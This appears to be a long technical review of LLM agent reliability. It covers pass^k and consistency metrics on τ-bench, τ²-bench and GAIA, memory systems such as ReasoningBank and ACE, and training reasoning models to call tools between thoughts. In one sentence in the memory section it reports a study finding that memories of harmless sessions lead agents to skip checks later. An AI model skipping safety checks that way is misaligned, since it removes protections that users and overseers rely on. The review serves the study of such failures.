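Two years after ReAct, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure pass^k with τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. For one task, pass^k is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts. Researchers run the task n times, count the successes c, and estimate

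pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This method overestimates pass^4 on average, because lucky results raise the fourth power more than unlucky ones lower it.

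Two agents can both average 80% but differ in pass^4. If the first has an 80% chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the second always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^4 is 0.80. The second agent is easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

A measure with a similar name, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. On pass@4, the first agent scores 99.8% and the second still scores 80%, which reverses their ranking.

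### τ-bench's comparison of agent methods

τ-bench sets customer-service tasks like those of τ²-bench, and the agent has to follow a company's written policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues compared ReAct and Act agents, which wrote their actions as ordinary text, with an agent that used function calling, in which the model produces tool calls in a structured format that its developer has trained it to use.

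Function calling did best, and ReAct generally beat Act. Adding a "think" tool, which let the function-calling agent write a thought between calls, did not improve results. Even the best method was inconsistent. GPT-4o with function calling solved over 60% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

The code repository, Sierra's *tau-bench*, lists results for GPT-4o on the 50 airline tasks (Sierra is the company that developed the test):

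| Method | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.420 | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
| Act | 0.365 | 0.217 | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| ReAct | 0.325 | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.160 |

Act leads ReAct on a single attempt, but ReAct leads from pass^2 onwards. At pass^4 its lead is only eight tasks to seven, which is too small to show that thoughts make an agent more consistent. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the airline test, 24 of the 50 tasks also have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, so an agent that handles one of them correctly may be marked as failing every time.

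### Consistency in 2026

Single-attempt scores on these tests have risen a lot since 2024. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. In March 2026 it released harder banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. The best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, scored 25.5% on pass^1 and 9.3% on pass^4. By May, the best pass^1 had reached 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the developers of τ²-bench.

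In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied consistency more closely. They ran each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. The GAIA agents used a ReAct-style loop.

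For a task with observed success rate p̂, they define outcome consistency as

(2p̂ − 1)²

and average it over the tasks. The value is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.

The agent ranked first on Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page had an average success rate of 83.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.77. It ran each of 26 tasks five times, so these figures imply that it succeeded every time on 16 to 19 tasks and had mixed results on seven to nine. Another agent succeeded 80.8% of the time but had a consistency of 0.65, lower than the 0.69 of an agent that succeeded 32.1% of the time.

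These differences between runs appeared even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Rounding in a server's arithmetic can depend on what else the server is processing, and the resulting tiny change in probability can be enough to change one word. In an agent, that word may change an action, which changes every later observation. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

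Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This score also covers robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, because a weak model that fails a task all five times counts as fully consistent.

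The data company Toloka found lower reliability on about 1,000 private office tasks in fields such as logistics and banking. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (De la Gueronniere, 2026) describes more than 75,000 runs with 18 models. The best model, GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort, succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of the tasks (pass^5). For most models, single-attempt scores were 11 to 23 points higher than pass^5. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate, but the gap is consistent with the other results.

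De la Gueronniere also looked at tasks where a model had both succeeded and failed. In about three-quarters of the cases where a GPT or Claude model failed such a task more than once, all of its failed runs contained the same wrong entry. In one task, a guest had rented a property that was advertised as having three bedrooms but had only two. GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund in all five runs, but it recorded it as "full" in three and wrongly as "partial" in two.

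De la Gueronniere calls this a stable misconception about the policy. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field can only be "full" or "partial", so every wrong answer is the same. But if the diagnosis is right, retrying may just repeat the mistake, while a rule learned from experience about how to classify such refunds could remove it. The agents could already read the company's policy, so the rule would have to settle a case that the policy left unclear to them.

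### Reworded requests and failing tools

Users rarely phrase a request the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They then divided an agent's success rate on the paraphrases by its rate on the original wording, capping the result at 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the reworded ones would score 0.85.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers both tests, the 15 agents score between 0.76 and 0.96 on this measure. The newest models are only modestly better than older ones. A paraphrase can omit a detail the task needs, so some of the drop may come from worse instructions rather than the agent.

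The agents coped better with broken tools. The researchers injected faults, such as failed logins and error messages, with a probability of 20%. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their original success rate. This is a mild test if retrying gets past a fault, because if calls fail independently, three in a row will all fail less than 1% of the time.

Retrying doesn't help when the cause of the failure persists, as with a missing file. ReAct agents already had this problem in 2022, when they repeated the same useless search. In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) tested an agent on 53 GAIA tasks before and after adding more planning and recovery steps. The number of correct answers fell from 29 to 27, with six tasks going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Each version was run only once, so ordinary variation could explain those changes. But the added steps clearly didn't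 reduce tool failures, as mentions of them in the logs rose from 170 to 282.

### Does memory make agents more consistent?

Memory could make an agent more consistent by showing it the same working solution every time, or less consistent because a longer prompt gives it more to misread or misapply.

*MemComposer* (2026) is among the few papers to report pass^k with and without memory. Xie, Xu and colleagues tested two small frozen models on 100 τ²-bench tasks, four times each. The memory contained the agent's own past runs, each with a review the same model wrote afterwards. It stayed fixed during the tests. This matters because pass^k assumes independent attempts, and an agent that remembered its first attempt would have an advantage on the second.

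The methods differ in how they choose past runs for the prompt. The simplest takes the runs most similar to the new request. MemRL learns from outcomes which memories are useful. MemComposer uses a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, to pick a set of runs and put them in order. These are the averages over the retail, airline and telecom tasks, in percent:

| Memory | Qwen3-4B, pass^1 | Qwen3-4B, pass^4 | Ministral-3-8B, pass^1 | Ministral-3-8B, pass^4 |
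|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Most similar runs | 44.4 | 20.0 | 56.9 | 35.0 |
| MemRL | 44.6 | 17.5 | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| MemComposer | 50.8 | 32.5 | 63.5 | 40.0 |

Memory improved both measures on average, but it improved pass^4 less consistently. Xie and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing memories with two models in three domains, and compared each of the 42 combinations with the agent that had no memory. Average success rose in all 42 comparisons, while pass^4 rose in 34, stayed the same in four and fell in four.

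On the retail tasks, MemRL raised Qwen's average from 45.6% to 56.9%, but its pass^4 fell from 30.0% to 22.5%. The agent solved nine of the 40 tasks every time, down from twelve, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that the agent had become more dependable.

The order in which the harness presents memories also matters. In one task, the agent succeeded in all four attempts when it was given five past runs in the order MemComposer chose, and in none when the same runs were sorted by similarity.

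Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025), in *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, also ran each task five times, on copies of real websites. The memory they tested stores what the agent did on a given page and what happened next. It raised average success across five models from 40.3% to 44.1%. Reliability, which they define as the success rate on tasks that the agent solved at least once, rose from 74.5% to 79.0%. This is a weaker measure than pass^k, because an agent that solved every task in exactly four of five runs would score 80% on it and zero on pass^5. Bi and colleagues also develop the agent they tested.

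Most work on memory, including the original study of ExpeL, reports only averages. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) gives average reward and single-attempt success for its trained memory agent. An average leaves open what kind of improvement the memory brought. Suppose an agent always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, and memory raises its average to 60%. At least three things could have happened:

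- The agent now always solves ten more tasks, and pass^4 rises from 50% to 60%.
- It now solves 20 of the impossible tasks half the time, and pass^4 rises only to about 51%.
- It now solves 30 of the impossible tasks half the time but has become equally erratic on ten that it used to solve, and pass^4 falls to about 43%.

Hardly any research has examined whether agents succeed every time when they use plain-language rules like ExpeL's. Xie and colleagues tested only whole past runs with reviews, and they point out that facts and rules might behave differently. Even pass^k would miss some changes in behavior because it measures only outcomes. For example, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that memories of harmless sessions can lead agents to skip checks later.

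Random variation also makes it hard for an agent to tell which lessons to keep. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Qiyan Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that adds a learned skill, a reusable written procedure, whenever its average reward goes up. It accepted one skill after a gain of 0.006, when the standard error of the reward was about 0.004. A separate test on held-out examples showed no measurable benefit from that skill. With 314 examples, the researchers could measure a single skill's contribution only to within about 0.04, so checking a gain of 0.006 would take far more runs than the agent had made.

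## From prompt to training: reasoning models that think between tool calls

In 2022, ReAct used a few solved tasks in the prompt to get a frozen model to cycle through thought, action and observation. By 2026, developers were training models to follow the same cycle. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from prompting, with ReAct as the standard loop, to fine-tuning on examples of tool use and then to reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues had already fine-tuned small PaLM models on ReAct trajectories.

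### Tool calls as structured data

ReAct agents wrote each action as a line of ordinary text. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o failed every ALFWorld game because the harness couldn't pick out the command. The function-calling agent on τ-bench used native tool calling, which puts each call in a separate object that names a tool and gives its inputs.

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. Claude, Anthropic's model, calls a weather tool, and the call includes an ID. The harness runs the tool and returns the temperature, 88°F, with the same ID. Claude can then answer or think again. Its thoughts come in their own blocks, so the harness no longer has to separate them from commands.

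This format removes the parsing problem, but it doesn't determine when the model should think and when it should call a tool. ReAct's exemplars used to show the model when to do each, but without them, the timing depends on training.

### Reasoning models that ignored the tool

A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Such a model may still need further training to mix thoughts and actions. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 reasoning models a Python interpreter and problems from BeyondAIME, a test of competition mathematics. Over 400 attempts, the larger model, with 30 billion weights, almost never ran code. The smaller one, with 4 billion, ran code about once in 14 attempts. With the interpreter available, the larger model's accuracy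 fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, and the smaller one's from 54.3% to 50.3%.

The tool instructions in the prompt presumably disrupted the models' reasoning, since the models hardly used the tool and bad results from it therefore can't explain the drop. This fragility probably isn't specific to reasoning models, although Cheng and colleagues treat it that way. In their own figures, a Qwen3 model without the long-reasoning training lost even more accuracy, falling from 51.3% to 39.5%, and it ran code 1.38 times per attempt. The reasoning models differed mainly in rarely using the tool.

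When they did run code, they often ran it too late. In one counting problem, the larger model calculated by hand that the answer was 2420 ÷ 32, which is not a whole number and so can't be a count. It then wrote a single program with the same wrong assumptions. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75 instead of 88.

Reinforcement learning alone didn't solve the problem. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Qwen3 reasoning model with a Python tool, and it almost stopped calling the tool even though the reward included a small bonus for each call. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows in some attempts, and this model got most of its reward by reasoning without the tool. Yu and colleagues add that such models do call search tools when a question requires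 knowledge they lack. The models therefore seem to avoid tools when they can attempt the whole problem by reasoning alone.

### A training recipe, step by step

Cheng and colleagues then trained both models to interleave reasoning and code. They first chose a teacher, a stronger model whose solutions the student would imitate. Two candidates had nearly equal accuracy but used the interpreter differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ran short pieces of code on 99.7% of problems and built on earlier results, since the interpreter kept variables between calls. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs and used the interpreter on only 66.4% of problems.

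Cheng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter student on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. After imitating gpt-oss-120b, the student made 29.3 tool calls and wrote 37,200 tokens per problem. After imitating MiniMax-M2.7, it made 1.2 calls, wrote 68,300 tokens and was less accurate. They therefore chose gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, arguing that a small model can write short snippets more reliably than long programs.

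Next they selected problems from a pool of about 347,000, keeping those that the teacher solved much more often with code than without it. On problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, the small model scored 58.3% before training, 69.6% after training on random problems and 75.0% after training on the selected ones.

The trajectories also have to show real tool use. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two datasets. Earlier researchers had made the first by replacing some steps in finished chains of reasoning with tool calls. The second contained records of a model using tools from start to finish. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the model averaged 3.7% after training on the first and 29.8% after training on the second. The datasets differed in other ways too, but Yu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the first gave worse results because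 a call inserted afterwards doesn't show why the model needed the tool at that point, or how it recovered from an error.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training only on trajectories with code made the small model worse at working without it. Its BeyondAIME score without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. In one of those answers, the model wrote a Python program with no interpreter available, invented the output and treated it as evidence, then repeated almost the same line more than 1,500 times. Adding text-only solutions to the training data brought the score back to 49.0%. Discarding trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens raised the HMMT score with tools from 78.3% to 82.5%.

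The researchers then had to decide when to stop the imitation training. After one pass through the data, the larger model called the tool often but did worse than before, because it had copied the form of tool use without learning what the calls were for. After eight passes, the calls had begun to help. After sixteen, its single-attempt accuracy was higher still, but it was also copying incidental habits of the teacher, such as the length of its answers. Reinforcement learning worked only from the eight-pass version. Training collapsed from the other two, including the sixteen-pass version, which had scored highest.

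For reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues collected 4,325 hard problems. The model attempts each one eight times, and the reward r depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A standard formula compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (r − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the text the model wrote in the correct attempts more likely, and the text in the wrong ones less likely.

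Every thought and call in an attempt gets the same advantage, so one attempt can't show which call helped. But if attempts that run code at a certain kind of moment succeed more often, training on many problems makes such calls more common. Cheng and colleagues gave no reward for using the tool. They relied on problems that were too hard to solve by reasoning alone, which made the tool useful.

Training for other tasks may need more guidance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes trajectories with thousands of actions, where a single reward at the end provides little information about any one action. MiniMax therefore also penalized malformed tool calls and rewarded well-structured reasoning steps and fast completion.

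Cheng and colleagues' full recipe reversed the effect of the Python tool on BeyondAIME:

| Model | Without tool (%) | With tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, before training | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, after training | 71.0 | 82.5 |

The trained models also improved on tests of science and programming, although all the training problems were mathematical. The larger model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 61.5% to 73.2%. These gains are some evidence that the training generalizes to new subjects, but the models had learned with a single tool, and the results don't show whether they would alternate between reasoning and tool calls as well with a web browser or a shop's order system.

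### Longer thought or more frequent calls

How much a model should think before each call is less clear. Yu and colleagues tracked the length of each round of thinking and the number of calls while they trained several models. The strongest models thought longer and made fewer calls than the weaker ones, and their calls succeeded more often, over 70% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that a few deliberate calls are better than many quick ones.

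However, their models differed in starting ability and training method, and the researchers didn't vary only the length of thought. A better model may simply need fewer calls and write better ones. The comparison of teachers suggests the opposite, since the student that made 29 calls beat the student that made one. But it doesn't isolate the effect of call frequency either, because the two teachers' solutions differed in more than the number of calls.

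The two findings can both be true. Many of the quick calls that Yu and colleagues observed failed, while gpt-oss-120b's short snippets reused one another's results. Whether a call returns something the model can use in its next step may matter more than how many calls it makes. Both studies concern mathematics with a Python interpreter, where a failed call does little harm, so an agent that issues refunds has more reason to think before it acts.

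Thinking longer can't always replace a tool. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests whether models can recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. The model receives the terms found so far and a set of data, and has to cancel the effect of the known terms to find the next one. As the list of known terms grew, the accuracy of models without tools collapsed, and smaller models failed sooner than the most advanced ones. Models that could write and run code did not collapse in this way. The prompt contained all the necessary information, so code helped by carrying out the computation, whereas ReAct's Wikipedia searches had helped by supplying facts.

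### Keeping earlier thoughts in the context

A ReAct agent's thoughts stay in its context because they are ordinary text, like everything else there. A reasoning model's thinking comes in separate blocks, often much longer than a ReAct thought, and a harness can delete them after each call. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* uses the term reasoning-state persistence for keeping them. If Hₜ is the history at step t, rₜ the reasoning, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation, the two options are:

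- reasoning kept: Hₜ₊₁ = (Hₜ, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)
- reasoning dropped: Hₜ₊₁ = (Hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Suppose an agent looking for a bug reads a file and concludes that the bug must be elsewhere. If the harness drops the reasoning, the next context contains the file but not the conclusion, so the agent may have to repeat the analysis or may reach a different result.

MiniMax (2025) published scores for the first M2 model with earlier reasoning kept and with it dropped:

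| Test | Kept | Dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The gains on customer service and web search are large. The gain on software is 11 of 500 problems, little more than one standard error, and could be chance. A coding agent may depend less on its old thoughts because its edits and test results remain in the files and the history. Yet *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large improvements, though it gives no figures for its own ablation.

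MiniMax had trained M2 on trajectories in which each thought could build on earlier ones, so deleting the earlier thoughts put the model in a situation it hadn't trained for. The experiment therefore measures how much worse M2 performs when it is run incorrectly, and a model trained without its old thoughts might lose much less. But the loss did affect customers, many of whom were dropping the reasoning unintentionally because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send it back.

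Even MiniMax deleted earlier thoughts in its 2026 web-search tests. Once the history passed 30% of the maximum context, or about 58,000 tokens, the harness removed all the model's replies and the tool results so that the search could continue. The company's next model, MiniMax M3, accepts up to a million tokens, which leaves more room for old thoughts.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's models handle it

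Anthropic's original notebook for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, explains that the model thought before requesting a tool but not after receiving the result. It resumed thinking only after the user's next message. The updated version, *Extended Thinking with Tool Use* (Albert, 2025), states that Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also think between calls, after it has read the results. The model decides how much to think, within an effort level that the developer sets.

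Anthropic's *Steering thinking* tells developers to return thinking blocks unmodified, especially during tool use, because the blocks contain the reasoning behind the tool calls. According to the third-party notes *anthropic adaptive thinking*, models from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards also keep thinking from earlier turns by default.

OpenAI's interface can return the reasoning as encrypted items. According to OpenAI's reference page *websocket events*, developers can use these items to continue a conversation when OpenAI stores nothing. Developers who manage the context themselves should include the items in later turns, according to a specification quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*.

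Guidance quoted in another forum thread, *Responses API Context Management*, gives a narrower rule. When returning a tool result, the developer must include all the reasoning since the user's last message, but reasoning from older turns doesn't reach the model even if the developer sends it. That guidance may predate the GPT-6 models. If it still applies, an OpenAI agent keeps its reasoning through a series of tool calls but loses it when the user sends another message. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also lists a compaction feature, which carries forward a shortened, encrypted form of the conversation.

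These arrangements remove one of the advantages that Yao and colleagues claimed for ReAct, that a person could correct an agent by editing its thoughts. Anthropic's thinking blocks carry a signature, and any change makes them invalid. Developers can't read or edit OpenAI's encrypted items. They can still steer such an agent with a new instruction, but not by deleting a false sentence from its reasoning.

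### What remains of ReAct as a prompt

A model trained to interleave thinking with tool calls doesn't need ReAct's examples to learn the format. Researchers still use the loop, partly because a simple harness makes models easier to compare. Rabanser and colleagues used a ReAct-style loop for their GAIA agents in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison describes a "Bash Only" ranking on SWE-bench Verified, which runs every model in the same small agent with a command line as its only tool. Liu and colleagues found that prompted thoughts still help some small open models on ALFWorld.

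Many developers add planners, checkers and recovery steps around the loop. The ChromaFlow experiment is weak evidence that these may not help. After such an expansion, Mittal's agent went from 29 correct GAIA answers to 27. Ten results changed, six for the worse and four for the better, and if each were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four. Still, the extra steps brought no visible gain, and the run took 9% longer and logged more than twice as many program errors.

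The baseline already had a planner, so the experiment didn't compare planning with a plain ReAct loop. A later version, with stricter controls on its search provider and no changes during the run, solved 30 tasks, only one more than the baseline. The three versions are therefore indistinguishable on accuracy.

Additions that target a known fault may do better. MiniMax had its M2.7 model revise a programming agent's harness over 100 rounds of analysing failures, changing the code and testing the result. The model added loop detection to address the same repetition that trapped ReAct agents in 2022. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a 30% improvement on the company's internal tests, but it doesn't separate the effect of loop detection from that of the other changes.

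## After ExpeL: conditional rules, workflows and memories updated in use

ExpeL left three problems unsolved. Its agent received the full list of rules for every task, including rules that didn't apply. Many of the rules were vague. The agent also stopped learning before it was put to use, so it started its hundredth real task with the same rules as its first. Later systems address one or more of these problems. They differ in what they store, when they add to it, how they choose items for a new task, and how they remove bad ones.

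An invented failure helps to compare them. The manager of an online shop asks an agent to cancel every unpaid order from March. The order list shows 20 orders per page. The agent filters the list, cancels the unpaid orders on the first page and reports that it has finished, without opening the second page, which has seven more.

### Rules tied to a situation

AutoGuide (2024) attaches each rule to a description of the situation in which it applies. Like ExpeL, it starts from recorded successes and failures at the same task. A model finds the point where a successful and a failed run diverge, describes the situation there and writes a rule for it. Before each action, a model describes the agent's current situation, and the harness adds only the rules stored for matching situations to the prompt. For example, a rule about cancelling orders would be included when the agent is on the order page,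 but not when it is editing a product description.

Such a rule can also be more specific, for example by naming a button that exists on only one kind of page. But if the model misdescribes the situation, the agent never sees the guideline it needs, which can't happen when every rule is in the prompt. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents*, also object that AutoGuide's guidelines, like ExpeL's rules, form a flat list that mixes broad strategies with single actions.

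AutoGuide still learned only from runs collected beforehand, so it did not add guidelines or remove bad ones during use. AutoManual, from the same year, came a little closer to learning in use because it revised its rules while its agent practised in the environment. It then organised the rules into a manual, but the manual was complete before the agent faced the test tasks.

### Stored procedures

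Voyager (2023), an agent for the game Minecraft, stored programs instead of advice. Once a program had completed its task in the game, the system saved it under a description of its purpose so the agent could retrieve and rerun it later. A program specifies exactly what to do, but it helps only where the agent can act through code, and a change to the interface can break it.

Agent Workflow Memory (2024) applied a similar idea to websites, but stored the procedures as text. A model reads successful runs and writes down reusable sequences of steps, with placeholders for the details. For example, it might turn a run that cancelled order 1042 into a workflow to open the order list, search for an order number, open that order and press the cancel button. The system can also add workflows during use, after runs that a model judges successful. Longer workflows can build on shorter ones.

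Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, cite gains for the method of 24.6% on Mind2Web, a test built from recorded tasks on real websites, and 51.1% on WebArena. These gains are relative, so an increase of 51.1% would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. They also note that the method learns nothing from failures. It would store nothing from the March run unless the judging model wrongly classified it as a success, in which case it would store a procedure that stops after one page.

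### ReasoningBank: lessons from every run

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, had an agent learn during use from both successes and failures. The memory starts empty, and tasks arrive one at a time. For each task, the system does the following:

1. It finds the earlier request most similar to the new one, by comparing embeddings, and adds the lessons from that task to the prompt.
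2. The agent attempts the task in a ReAct-style loop. Its instructions tell it to discuss at each step whether it will use each lesson.
3. The same model, now acting as a judge, labels the run a success or a failure.
4. The model writes up to three lessons. After a success, it explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it looks for the cause and a way to prevent it.
5. The system adds the lessons to the memory, along with the request and the full trajectory.

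Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. From the March run, the model might write a lesson titled "Check for more pages", advising the agent to look for page controls before treating a list as complete. The agent would see this lesson the next time someone asks it to change many orders.

ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena with all three models tested. Ouyang and colleagues used 684 of the tasks, leaving out those that involve maps. The figures are success rates in percent:

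| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank with extra attempts | 51.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised the share of issues resolved from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent also needed fewer steps. In one shopping task, an agent without memory took 29 steps to buy the best-rated men's shoes that met certain conditions, largely because it couldn't find the filter for men's products. It took ten steps when it had a stored lesson about filtering by category. The shorter runs offset about two-fifths of the tokens used to judge runs and write lessons, so total token use still rose by about 4%.

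Because many WebArena tasks share a template, the scores on that test combine general learning with practice on near-repeats.

Showing fewer lessons worked better than showing more. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory and 49.7% with the lessons from one earlier task. Its success rate fell to 46.0% with lessons from two earlier tasks and 44.4% with lessons from four. These results support the idea that showing every rule, as ExpeL does, can hurt performance, though the difference between using one earlier task and four is only about ten of the 187 shopping tasks.

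Learning from failures also seems to have helped. With lessons from successes alone, the agent scored 46.5% on the shopping tasks, completing about six fewer than it did with lessons from both successes and failures. When Ouyang and colleagues gave failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory, its score dropped from 44.4% to 42.2%. A system needs to handle failed runs differently because they aren't procedures worth copying.

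ReasoningBank has no way to remove a bad lesson. Its developers deliberately left out merging and deletion to isolate the effect of the lessons' content. That would become a problem in a long deployment. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that outdated knowledge can still be close in meaning to the current task. If the shop redesigned its order page, retrieval by similarity would keep bringing up lessons about the old one.

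### How the agent judges its own runs

The judge in ReasoningBank receives the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply. Its instructions differ by type of task. When the user wants information, the reply must contain it, and the judge should check that the agent did enough to find it. When the user wants something changed, the judge should examine the actions and the final page and ignore the reply.

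In the March run, the judge would therefore disregard the agent's claim to have finished. But the page open at the end of the run would show no unpaid orders, and the judge would have to detect that it was only the first of two pages. If it didn't, the model would write a lesson on why the approach succeeded, and the memory would then contain advice to repeat the mistake.

On the shopping tasks, the judge agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time. To test how much these errors matter, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with true ones and then flipped some at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and highest when all of them were. They conclude that the method is robust to errors in judging.

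That conclusion is too strong, because a real judge's errors are systematic. A judge that overlooks second pages will keep overlooking them, and each time the memory gains another copy of the same bad lesson. Randomly flipped labels spread the damage over unrelated lessons. The experiment shows that ReasoningBank tolerates occasional bad lessons, but it doesn't test what happens when the judge keeps making the same error.

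### Combining memory with extra attempts

An agent can often do better by trying a task several times and keeping the best result. Ouyang and colleagues combined this with ReasoningBank in two ways. In the parallel version, the agent makes k separate attempts with the same lessons in its prompt. A model then compares the attempts, looks for what the better ones share, and writes up to five lessons from the whole set. In the sequential version, the agent makes one attempt and rechecks it several times, and its notes from these checks also contribute to the memory.

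Comparing attempts lets the model see differences that a single run can't show. If three attempts at the March task stop after the first page and two continue to the second, the difference is easy to see. ExpeL's pairs of failed and successful runs allowed the same kind of comparison, but ExpeL needed feedback from the environment to identify which run had succeeded.

With memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 49.7% to 55.1% when it made five parallel attempts per shopping task and a model chose the best one. The sequential version reached 54.5%. Without memory, five attempts raised the score only from 39.0% to 42.2%.

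To separate the effect of better lessons from that of choosing the best attempt, Ouyang and colleagues also scored one attempt picked at random, which succeeded 53.0% of the time. This suggests that better lessons account for 3.3 points of the improvement, or about six tasks, and choosing the best attempt for the other 2.1, a modest total for five times as many attempts.

### Cheatsheets and playbooks

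Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) also learns during use, but keeps one running document for the model to consult. After each problem, the model rewrites the sheet, keeping the strategies and code it rates as useful and dropping the rest. A second version retrieves similar past problems and uses them to update the sheet before answering. Neither version needs to be given the correct answers. Bad advice stays in the sheet unless the model leaves it out of a rewrite, and a rewrite can also lose good advice.

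Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE (2025), was a response to that weakness. A model tends to shorten a long document and lose details each time it rewrites it. Suppose the shop agent's document states that the order page shows 20 orders at a time and that the filter resets after every cancellation. A rewrite might replace both facts with the advice to check lists carefully. Later rewrites cannot recover the lost facts, because the model no longer has the original runs.

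ACE avoids this by changing the document, which it calls a playbook, through small edits. It divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model:

- The generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt.
- The reflector reads the run and any feedback from the environment, works out what helped or went wrong, and marks which playbook entries were useful or harmful.
- The curator turns the reflector's findings into a few new entries.

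Ordinary program code then adds the new entries and updates the counts of helpful and harmful uses. Existing entries keep their wording, so later edits don't erase facts learned early. A separate step compares embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates. After the March run, the curator might add one entry about the page length and leave the rest unchanged.

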